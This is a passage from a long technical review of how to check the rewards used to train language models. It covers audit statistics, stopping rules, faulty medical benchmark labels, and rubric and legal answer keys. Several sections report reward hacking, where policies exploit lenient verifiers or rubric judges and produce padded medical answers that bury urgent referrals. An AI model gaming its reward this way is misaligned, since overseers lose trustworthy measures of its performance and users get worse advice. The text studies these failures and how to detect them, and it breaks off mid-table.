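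Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents. The judges' sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories, but between 0.18 and 0.48 on the third that were longest or had hit the length limit. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop, since long trajectories may also involve harder tasks. Whatever the cause, error rates averaged over one mix of trajectory lengths would be wrong for another.

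In their own simulation of four agents, based partly on real data, the correction was off by as much as 0.245. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 1.6% of the time, and in 250 repetitions it never ranked the four agents correctly. They had given the correction the exact error rates for the calibration data, so a larger calibration set would not have helped.

One fix is to estimate separate error rates for each type of trajectory, but this takes many labels. With trajectories divided into 48 types by length, task and use of tools, 600 labels gave adequate coverage of types that made up only 21% of the new agent's work. With 4,800 labels the figure was 80%, and the average error was still 0.077. Training makes this harder because the policy may start to produce a type of answer that isn't on the list.

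### Auditing with known probabilities

The alternative is to have experts check a random sample of the current policy's answers. Ameur and colleagues recommend augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), which combines these checks with predictions for all the answers.

1. Sample answers from the current policy and let the verifier grade them.
2. Predict each answer's chance of being correct from its verdict, length and other visible features.
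3. Choose which answers to audit by a random draw with a known probability, which may differ between answers but must never be zero.
4. For an unaudited answer, record the prediction. For an audited answer, record prediction + (label − prediction) / audit probability, where the label is 1 if the experts find the answer correct and 0 otherwise.
5. Average these values over all the answers.

Suppose the policy in the running example has begun to exploit its verifier, which now accepts 900 of 1,000 answers. The predictions date from before training, when 75% of accepted answers and 7.7% of rejected ones were correct.

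| | Answers | Prediction | Audit probability | Audited | Found correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 180 | 90 |
| Rejected | 100 | 0.077 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

The predictions alone add up to 683 correct answers. Among the 180 audited acceptances, the predicted number is 135, but the experts find only 90. Each of these audits represents five answers, so the shortfall of 45 removes 225 from the total. Among the rejected answers, the experts find 0.23 more correct answers than predicted, which adds 2.3 to the total. The estimate is 460 correct answers out of 1,000, or 0.46.

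The outdated predictions cause no bias, because the audits correct them. They only widen the 95% interval slightly, to ± 0.075 instead of the ± 0.069 that accurate predictions would give. In practice a team would refit the predictions using the new audits, without letting any answer's label influence its own prediction. When all audit probabilities are equal, the method is close to PPI++.

In the simulation of four agents, AIPW's bias stayed below 0.003 and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 94% to 95% of the time. The guarantee depends on choosing the answers to audit at random. If reviewers instead choose answers that look suspicious, nobody knows the audit probabilities and verification bias returns.

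The most efficient scheme audits each answer with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the answer is correct, so experts check uncertain answers more often. In a large simulation by Ameur and colleagues, however, auditing every answer with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% higher. Equal probabilities are also safer during training, because a new exploit will be most common among answers previously predicted to be almost certainly correct, which the most efficient scheme rarely audits.

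A team that needs only a lower bound can audit just the accepted answers. In the example, half of the audited acceptances are wrong, so the team estimates m at 0.45 and the lower bound at 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, just below the true accuracy.

### Looking at the results more than once

Reviewers often check the figures as labels come in and stop when the interval looks decisive. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for these repeated checks, each of which is another chance for it to miss the true accuracy. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 answers. The ordinary interval contained the true accuracy at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

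They replace it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. It can be understood as a set of bets. For each possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the recorded AIPW values will average more or less than θ. If that value is the true one, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval at any time contains every value of θ whose gambler has less than 20.

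Suppose an accepted answer has a prediction of 0.75 and an audit probability of 0.2. If the experts find it wrong, its recorded value is 0.75 − 0.75/0.2 = −3, which is 3.6 below the candidate θ = 0.60. A gambler who had bet a tenth of their money on lower values would then have 1 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.36 times as much. If nobody had audited the answer, its value would have been 0.75, and the gambler would have lost 1.5% of their money. The full method averages bets of several sizes in both directions, and keeps each one small enough that a single answer can't bankrupt the gambler.

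The confidence sequence contained the true accuracy throughout in 99.5% of the simulated audits, but it is wider than an ordinary interval. A team that fixes the number of audits in advance and looks at the result only once can use an ordinary interval.

The guarantee also assumes that θ doesn't change during the audit, which is true only of a frozen policy answering independently drawn prompts. Pooling answers from successive training steps would violate this assumption, so each checkpoint needs its own audit, although labels from earlier checkpoints can still improve the predictions. For the intervals from K checkpoints to all hold with 95% confidence, each needs an error rate of 5%/K. If the number of checkpoints isn't known in advance, the kth interval can use an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these rates never add up to more than 5%.

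### When to stop training

The policy's KL divergence from its starting point can't show when to stop training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that KL grows steadily during training while the true score rises to a peak and then falls, but finding that peak required a trusted score. A workable procedure relies mainly on the audits.

1. Before training, fix the definition of a correct answer, the checkpoints to audit, the number of audits and the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify continuing.
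2. At each checkpoint, freeze the policy, sample its answers to newly drawn prompts and audit a random selection. The experts should not see the verifier's verdicts.
3. Calculate an interval for θ that allows for the number of checkpoints and, if necessary, for repeated looks.
4. Continue only if accuracy has improved by at least the agreed amount on the best earlier checkpoint. If the result is unclear, collect more labels or stop.
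5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest lower limit, which may not be the last one.

This hypothetical example of the procedure uses 800 randomly chosen expert labels per checkpoint. Each interval has 98.75% confidence, so that all four hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Checkpoint | Pass rate | Audited accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
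| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.59 |

The team should stop at checkpoint 3 and return to checkpoint 2. The identity also indicates what went wrong, since m is at least R − θ. If the estimates are right, at least 35% of the policy's answers at checkpoint 3 are wrong but accepted. With 200 labels per checkpoint, the last two intervals would overlap, and a rule that required proof of harm before stopping would let training continue. Step 4 therefore requires evidence of improvement to continue. That is the safer default in fields such as medicine and law, though it will sometimes end a run that was still improving slowly.

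Between audits, a sudden change in answer length, a newly common phrase or a jump in KL is a good reason to bring the next audit forward. The absence of such signs isn't evidence of safety, because the training record can look the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct, as Moya and colleagues proved. For short answers, the KL cap can help determine how far apart audits may be. If an audit shows that m is at most 0.05 and the policy has since moved by 0.02 nats per answer, the unsimplified inequality guarantees that m is below 0.10. Restarting the calculation at each audited checkpoint keeps the distances small, but with answers of several thousand tokens, the policy may still move too far between audits for the bound to be useful.

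### When the audit labels are wrong

Ameur and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct. If they aren't, the audit estimates the share of answers that the experts endorse, and the same identity applies again:

θ = share endorsed − share wrong but endorsed + share right but not endorsed

If as many as 5% of the answers at checkpoint 2 are wrong but convincing enough for the experts to endorse, the lower limit on accuracy falls from 0.63 to 0.58. Increasing the audit from 800 labels to 80,000 would shrink the sampling error from 0.04 to 0.004 but would not reduce this 5-point loss.

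The experts' error rates can also change during training. A policy that learns to sound authoritative may get more wrong answers past both the experts and the verifier, especially if the verifier was trained on the experts' verdicts. An estimate of expert error made before training can therefore become outdated, like any other early calibration. At each audited checkpoint, a slower, more careful panel should recheck a random sample of the endorsed answers. If it rechecks 300 and finds no mistakes, at most about 1% of the endorsed answers are wrong by that panel's standard. However many answers the panel rechecks, it will still miss any mistakes it shares with the experts.

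## Medicine: faulty labels and physicians who disagree

A medical answer key can be wrong about a fact, such as a patient's risk score, or it can give one view as the correct answer to a question on which physicians disagree. Researchers have studied factual errors in MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores, and physician disagreement in HealthBench, which asks them for open-ended advice. MedCalc-Bench also includes training questions, and researchers now use rubrics like HealthBench's as rewards.

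### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

Each question in MedCalc-Bench contains a patient's notes from a published case report and asks for one of 55 scores or measurements, such as kidney function or depth of coma. The benchmark has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions. A numerical answer passes if it is within 5% of the label. To produce the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes with suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values, and Python scripts applied the formulas.

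Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found mistakes from all three steps. One question asks for a patient's anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The notes give sodium as 136, chloride as 101 and bicarbonate as 5, so the uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The correction adds 2.5 for every gram per decilitre that albumin is below 4. The notes don't include albumin, so GPT-4 used the haemoglobin value, 17.1, which is an impossible level for albumin. The label is therefore 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, and a policy that correctly replies that albumin is missing gets no reward.

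In another case, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one component twice. A third question requires a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. A faulty script can repeat the same error across many questions, and such errors accumulate in training.

### Three rounds of rechecking

Ye and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro review every test label, along with the extracted values and formula behind it. They ran the review five times, and for 279 labels (26.6%) at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. A physician checked seven of these labels and agreed with the criticism each time.

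The same model then calculated each score from scratch, with web search and a code tool but without seeing the original label. It could also answer that the notes didn't allow a calculation. The researchers generally accepted a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, which gave them labels for 887 questions. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of these questions, and on another 66 the model concluded that no score could be calculated. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

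Three physicians, all co-authors of the study, answered 50 questions on which the old and new labels conflicted, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases (74%) and the old label in 10 (20%).

### What the 50 cases can show

The physicians reviewed only cases where the old and new labels conflict, which epidemiologists call discrepant analysis. This method can still show which set of labels is better. Where the two sets agree, they are right or wrong together, so those questions have almost no effect on the difference in accuracy, though they do affect how accurate each set is. The table assumes that the 50 cases are representative of all 286 conflicts and varies the accuracy of the 601 labels on which the two sets agree.

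| Accuracy where old and new agree | Original labels overall | New labels overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 92% |
| 90% | 67% | 85% |
| 80% | 61% | 78% |

The new labels are about 17 points more accurate in every row, but the 50 cases probably don't represent all 286. The physicians first picked the scores that suited their specialties, then one researcher ranked the questions by the size of the conflict and sampled from that list. The study's appendix nevertheless applies the results to every conflict. It also treats 761 questions as having matching labels, although 160 of them have no new label.

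Ye and colleagues say that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to calculate, but the true share could be lower, because the physicians sided with the original label in a fifth of the conflicts they reviewed. If that rate held for all 286 conflicts, about 229 labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The share could also be higher, because no physician systematically checked the questions where the labels agree or those without a new label. If physicians had reviewed a random 50 of the 601 agreements and found no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate there would be about 6%, or 36 questions. We can safely conclude that a large share of the original labels is wrong, perhaps a fifth or more.

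The similar totals from the first two rounds add little support, since both rounds relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Voting among five runs of one model also can't catch the error when the model consistently misreads a scoring rule, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

Each question had only one physician, so the study couldn't measure how often two would have agreed. Some questions have more than one defensible answer. For example, the notes may cover several weeks when the question doesn't specify which day's score to give. Guidelines also change. To convert methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine, older US guidance was to multiply daily doses above 60 mg by 12, while the current guideline is to multiply by 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg is therefore equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule, which some states still publish, and 329 mg under the current one.

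The choice of labels also changes the scores of frontier models. Four of them scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. The higher scores may be too high, because a model gets credit for repeating Gemini's mistakes and the test leaves out the 160 questions on which Gemini's runs disagreed, which are probably among the hardest.

### Training on the old and new labels

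To see how the labels affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. At 256 questions per step, 300 steps would take each copy through the data about 17 times, so any wrong label could harm training repeatedly.

| Test | Source of the test labels | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
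|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed questions | Physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test questions | Mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Two later versions of MedCalc-Bench | The benchmark's builders | 61.6–63.0% | 63.0–64.2% |
| MedQA, a multiple-choice test | Exam answers | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% |

The direction of the effect is credible. The two runs differed only in their labels, the run with the new labels did better on every test, and the result on the 887 questions held across nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty.

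The size of the effect is much less certain. The published 95% interval for the 13.5-point gap on the physicians' cases, 10.6 to 16.6, is too narrow to account for the chance involved in which 50 questions the physicians reviewed, since 13.5 points is only about seven questions. The gap was also measured only on conflicts, where the choice of labels matters most. If the gap were the same on all 286 conflicts, and the two copies did equally well on the other 601 questions, it would be about 4 points across all 887.

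The measured gap on the 887 questions is about twice that, but the new labels determined both the training rewards and the test scores, so the copy trained on them may have gained some of its advantage by learning Gemini's habits. It also learned that "unknown" can be a correct answer, which the original labels never reward. The new labels give that answer for 7.4% of the test questions, so up to 7.4 points of the gap could come from declining to answer. Declining is useful when a value is missing, but it is a different skill from calculating scores more accurately. This difference might also explain why the gap shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.9 points on the later versions of the benchmark, if these contain few unanswerable questions.

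### When physicians grade open-ended advice

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a response's score is the points it earns divided by the total of the positive points. Some conversations also have criteria from a shared set of 34 "consensus criteria", such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

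OpenAI had physicians judge whether model responses met these 34 criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of their verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The verdicts covered 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion, nearly all graded by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade account for little of this disagreement. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%, so most of the variation was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was unclear, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

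Where the medicine itself was uncertain, physicians disagreed on only 13.4% of cases. They were judging whether a response met a criterion, and two physicians who would treat a patient differently may still agree that a response explains the uncertainty well. The low rate therefore doesn't show that physicians agree about contested treatments. The data also can't separate differences of opinion from inconsistent grading, because no physician graded the same case twice.

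### How a judge can outscore the average physician

Researchers compare model judges with these physicians using balanced F1. F1 for "met" verdicts is twice the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician mark as met, divided by the sum of the number the judge marks as met and the number the physician marks as met. Balanced F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met" verdicts. The averaging matters because physicians marked most criteria as met. A judge that accepted everything would agree with them 77% of the time, but its balanced F1 would be only about 0.44.

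*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubric training, gives a balanced F1 of 0.65 for the average physician and measures 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It cites 0.71 for GPT-4.1, which therefore agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose physicians have a common view of each case, but each one independently departs from it 12.9% of the time. Two physicians will then disagree 2 × 0.871 × 0.129 = 22.5% of the time, as in HealthBench, and agree 77.5% of the time. A judge that always gave the common view would agree with a physician 87.1% of the time. It would outscore the physicians by being more consistent, even if its medical knowledge were no better than theirs. It would still outscore them if the common view were outdated.

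An average can also hide areas where a judge is weak. On criteria about how complex a response should be, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and also found that model judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but that their reliability varied considerably between tasks.

### Exploiting the judge and exploiting the rubric

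A policy trained on rubric scores can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies, none used in training, regraded the answers.

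With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly accepted. All three panel members rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% at the end. Part of that rise may be mechanical, because once a policy stops improving, random errors make up more of the new acceptances. But the policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, which suggests the policy did get worse. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

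The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In just over a third of cases, they accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In another third, they gave credit for something the answer implied but never said.

A better judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When a panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Each setup had only one training run, but the pattern also appeared in science.

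Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did. The signal is worth monitoring, but it can't guarantee safety because Moya and colleagues' proof applies to it too.

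### Changing how criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the damage to the usual practice of adding up points. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria. Three concern an emergency: the instruction to go to hospital now, the reason it is urgent, and what to do on the way. The other two concern comfort at home. An answer that meets every criterion except the instruction to go to hospital scores four points, while one that meets only the three emergency criteria scores three.

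| | Sum of criteria | Each group counts only if complete |
|---|---|---|
| Omits "go to hospital now" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Covers only the emergency | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the scores for each criterion are simply added, training favours the answer that omits the most important advice. Grouping the emergency criteria reverses the ranking, because an answer that misses the essential criterion no longer gets credit for meeting the easier ones.

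The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with several versions of the reward. It measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each HealthBench conversation's own rubric, and appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training. The figures for the trained models are averages of three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
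| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the consensus criteria for that conversation. One criterion is that the response must not bury a referral in a long text. Shortening the answers barely helped. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most learning.

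Changing how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the loss. In the last row, each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels that group's points. Points from different groups still add up, so the policy could still gain points by adding material. Its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

It is unclear whether even the best of these rewards improved on the untrained model. In blind comparisons of the untrained model and the policy from the last row, made without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. Both judges preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum.

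Ordinary fine-tuning did better on appropriateness, reaching 66.3 with a model that imitated published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Choosing among six answers probably leaves much less room for exploitation than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. But the two methods also differ in who wrote the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

### Training only on what experts agree on

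Another approach is to reward only what experts agree on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google built RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A physician-led panel developed the criteria from 4,000 real questions, and a model selects the relevant ones for each new question. The researchers compared RubricsTree's grades with those of six other experts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an earlier grading method. Training with RubricsTree as the reward raised the HealthBench scores of Qwen models by up to 67% in relative terms.

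In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) look for agreement among models rather than among physicians. Three models propose criteria independently, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the criteria that were kept raised its score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 6.3 to 32.7. Training on criteria from a single model gave scores of 23.6 to 26.0. The score reached 36.4 when wrong statements were scored −1 instead of 0, and 39.0 when a judge also compared answers in groups with tied rewards.

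Some of the problems with summed rubrics remain. Under the −1 rule, an answer that gets two criteria right and one wrong averages 1/3, the same as an answer that gets one right and omits two. Three models can also agree on a criterion because they share a mistake. HealthBench-Hard scores, like the coverage scores above, can rise while the advice gets less appropriate, so the gains don't show whether the advice improved overall.

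HealthBench's data allow a rough estimate of how much it would help to require agreement between physicians. In the simple model above, a single physician's verdict differs from the common view 12.9% of the time. If developers kept only verdicts on which two physicians agreed, they would lose 22.5% of the cases, but only about 2% of the remaining verdicts would differ from the common view. This filter would not remove misconceptions that physicians share.

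Physicians who agree on criteria in advance can still disagree about whether an answer meets them. The 22.5% disagreement rate comes from criteria on which HealthBench's physicians had already reached a consensus. The choice of criterion explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagree, so the disagreement mostly arises when they apply a criterion to a particular answer. Physicians also can't grade every answer during training, since the runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produced 512 answers per step. A model has to apply the criteria instead, and its errors enter the rewards.

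Filtering the prompts before training is easier, but it may remove the cases where patients leave out important facts. In the HealthBench data with labels for uncertainty, each conversation has about 12 pairings of a response with a criterion. Dropping only the pairings on which physicians split would reduce the share of pairings that come from conversations with missing or unclear information from 40% to 36%. If developers instead dropped every conversation with at least one split, and splits were independent of each other, 18% of the conversations without uncertainty would remain, but only 2% of those with missing or unclear information. Real splits probably cluster in the same conversations, so more would remain, but the filter would still remove a larger share of the conversations where the policy needs to learn to ask questions.

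Training only on widely shared criteria would also leave out much of the detail of treatment. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. The shared criteria cover matters such as communication and safety. About 42% of all criteria appear in only one case, and many of these name particular drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds. A policy trained only on the shared criteria might learn to communicate well and refer emergencies without learning to choose a dose.

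Even a criterion that physicians endorse may not be essential. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of these cases, other physicians found that the answers met an average of only 34% of the criteria. Rewarding every criterion would therefore push a policy towards much fuller answers than physicians give, with the risks seen in the rubric experiments.

The largest gap is in questions where informed specialists recommend different treatments. In the first section's example, six specialists would operate and four would wait, so a criterion requiring either choice would fail a test of consensus. The trained policy will still have to answer such questions, and its answers will depend on habits it learned elsewhere, such as recommending a referral whenever possible.

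Before discarding a disputed question, developers should check whether the physicians had all the relevant facts, since missing information is the best-supported cause of disagreement in HealthBench. If the physicians still disagree, for example about whether to operate or wait, they may agree that a good answer should give the risks of both options and the facts about the patient that favour each. Those criteria can reward the policy for describing the choice fairly, but not for recommending one option over the other.

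## Law: court decisions, statutes and rubrics as answer keys

A US court of appeals held that a dredge was not a "vessel", following its earlier ruling on a similar construction platform, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. Heydari and Leowald (2026) mention the case in *Closing the Loop*, a proposal for training legal AI (not the mathematics study of the same name). An answer key based on the appeals court's decision would accurately record what that court decided, but it would train a model to give an answer that is now wrong.

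Developers of legal models mostly use four kinds of key, and none of them directly measures legal correctness.

| Key | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A court's order | One court reached this result | Whether other judges or a higher court would agree |
| An exam key | The examiners accept this option | Whether the law has changed, or another option is defensible |
| A citation check | The provision exists | Whether it applies to the case |
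| A rubric | The answer covers what its authors thought relevant | Whether they missed something |

### Exam keys and court records

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from China's judicial examination. The model earns a reward of 0.9 for choosing the answer in the key and 0.1 for using the right format. A language model can add up to 0.2 for sound reasoning, but it judges the reasoning against the same key, so a mistake in the key affects both the answer and reasoning rewards.

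The researchers also used the key to prepare the worked examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. They discarded sample answers that disagreed with the key. For a tenth of the rejected answers, they gave another model the question and the key's answer and asked it to explain that answer. Where the key is wrong or out of date, this produces a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

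*Legal∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses exam questions and Chinese court records, and multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that grows when the model's reasoning makes it more confident in that answer. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on five legal tasks from 70.5 to 73.5, mostly by improving its predictions of criminal sentences. But if the answer key is wrong, the method gives the largest reward to the reasoning that most increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

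### How often judges disagree

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide the same appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so a rubric built from those reasons would omit the factor that seems to have mattered most.

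The gap also implies a minimum level of disagreement. If every judge had upheld one defendant's conviction, 55% would have upheld the other's, and two judges picked at random from that second group would have disagreed about half the time. Averaged over both groups, about a quarter of pairs would have disagreed, which is the lowest rate a gap of this size allows. With about 16 judges per defendant, however, the gap is uncertain by 25 to 30 points in either direction.

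Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied what the applicable law required, whether it was a rule or a flexible standard, and which party deserved more sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no effect of sympathy. In a 2021 working paper on the same experiment, they reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary, they added that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

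Language models behave differently from judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details. In a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner reported that AI models also applied the rules consistently and without mistakes in a case about which jurisdiction's law to apply. So if a model used as a verifier disagrees with a court, either may be wrong, depending on whether "correct" means what the rules require or what courts do.

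The key's error rates depend on that choice, as in the earlier example of specialists divided over surgery. Suppose that in each of many cases, 85% of judges would rule one way and 15% the other. Two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a quarter of the time. If the key records the ruling of one randomly assigned judge in each case, and the policy always gives the majority view, the policy's pass rate is 0.85.

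| Meaning of "correct" | Policy's true accuracy | Key's Se | Key's Sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order this court made | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| The result most judges would reach | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Any result that at least 10% of judges would reach | 1 | 0.85 | Undefined, as no answer is wrong |

In the second row, J averages 0.7, but it is −1 on the 15% of prompts where the assigned judge took the minority view and 1 on the others. During training, the quirks of many individual judges may largely cancel out, but a tendency most judges share, such as favouring plaintiffs, would accumulate.

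J is close to zero when judges are evenly split. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on real cases where the judges had disagreed, and counted the winning party as the right answer. It reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the court slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. All three models agreed with each other more than with the court, perhaps because they had similar training or because the short summaries they read favoured one side. As with the panels of judges described earlier, their agreement is poor evidence of the right answer.

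### Turning a judgment into a rubric

A court's judgment contains more information than its final order. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses this additional information to build LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts of each case and arranged the disputed issues in a tree.

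In one case, a family claims a payout from an insurer after a death. The claim and the court's order form the root of the tree. Below them is the question of whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Each issue includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

An answer earns 5 points for predicting the final order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues below the root, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. The 2 points and the 3 points are each divided equally among those issues.

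The researchers excluded judgments containing terms such as "negligence rate", which suggest that the judge had discretion. This makes the order a more reliable answer key, but it removes many of the cases where judges would disagree. The facts also come from the judgment, so the task never involves choosing which witness to believe. A good argument that neither the parties nor the court raised is missing from the tree, so it earns no reward.

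Two groups of lawyers used these rubrics to grade models' answers to 44 cases. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This shows that lawyers can apply the rubrics consistently, but not that they would have decided the cases as the court did. Agreement can be much lower on questions that require more judgment. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts rated the parties' satisfaction in the same 50 simulated mediations, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.34.

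Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO, using either the full rubric or the final order alone as the reward. One language model graded answers during training, and a different one graded the test answers.

| Reward | Test score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.02 |
| Final order only | 4.31 |
| Full rubric | 4.77 |

The full-rubric policy has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same scoring system that the test uses. But it also predicted the final order more accurately than the policy trained only to predict that order, which is better evidence that the rubric helped.

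A likely reason is that the rubric gives the policy more to learn from. The researchers sampled eight answers per case. If a policy predicts the order correctly 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight will contain no correct prediction, and it will learn nothing from those groups if only the order is rewarded. The rubric can still distinguish between answers that get different issues right. However, the researchers did only one training run with each reward, and the rubric run took 41.6 hours, compared with 18.6 for the order-only run. Grading every issue presumably accounts for some of the difference, but the policy may also have trained for more steps.

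The rubric reward made the policy's conclusions more accurate, but the policy mentioned fewer of the issues. The scoring helps explain this, because in a tree with six issues below the root, mentioning one earns 0.33 points, while the right order earns 5. Suppose the policy would get a difficult issue wrong. If discussing it lowers the chance of predicting the right order by more than about 7 percentage points, the policy scores higher on average by leaving it out. The medical policies described earlier had the opposite incentive, because their rubrics mostly rewarded including more material. For a lawyer preparing a case, an omitted counterargument can be a serious failure even when the predicted order is right.

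### Rewarding real citations

Language models sometimes invent statutes, so a reward for citing real ones seems useful. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked every citation in a model's reasoning against a database of Chinese law. A citation counts as real if its name and number match a provision and its quoted text appears word for word in the official version. The reward is the share of citations that are real.

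The researchers started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and added this reward to their main rewards for legal tasks. They applied it throughout GRPO training for one copy of the model and on a schedule for the other.

| | Before GRPO | Reward always on | Reward on a schedule |
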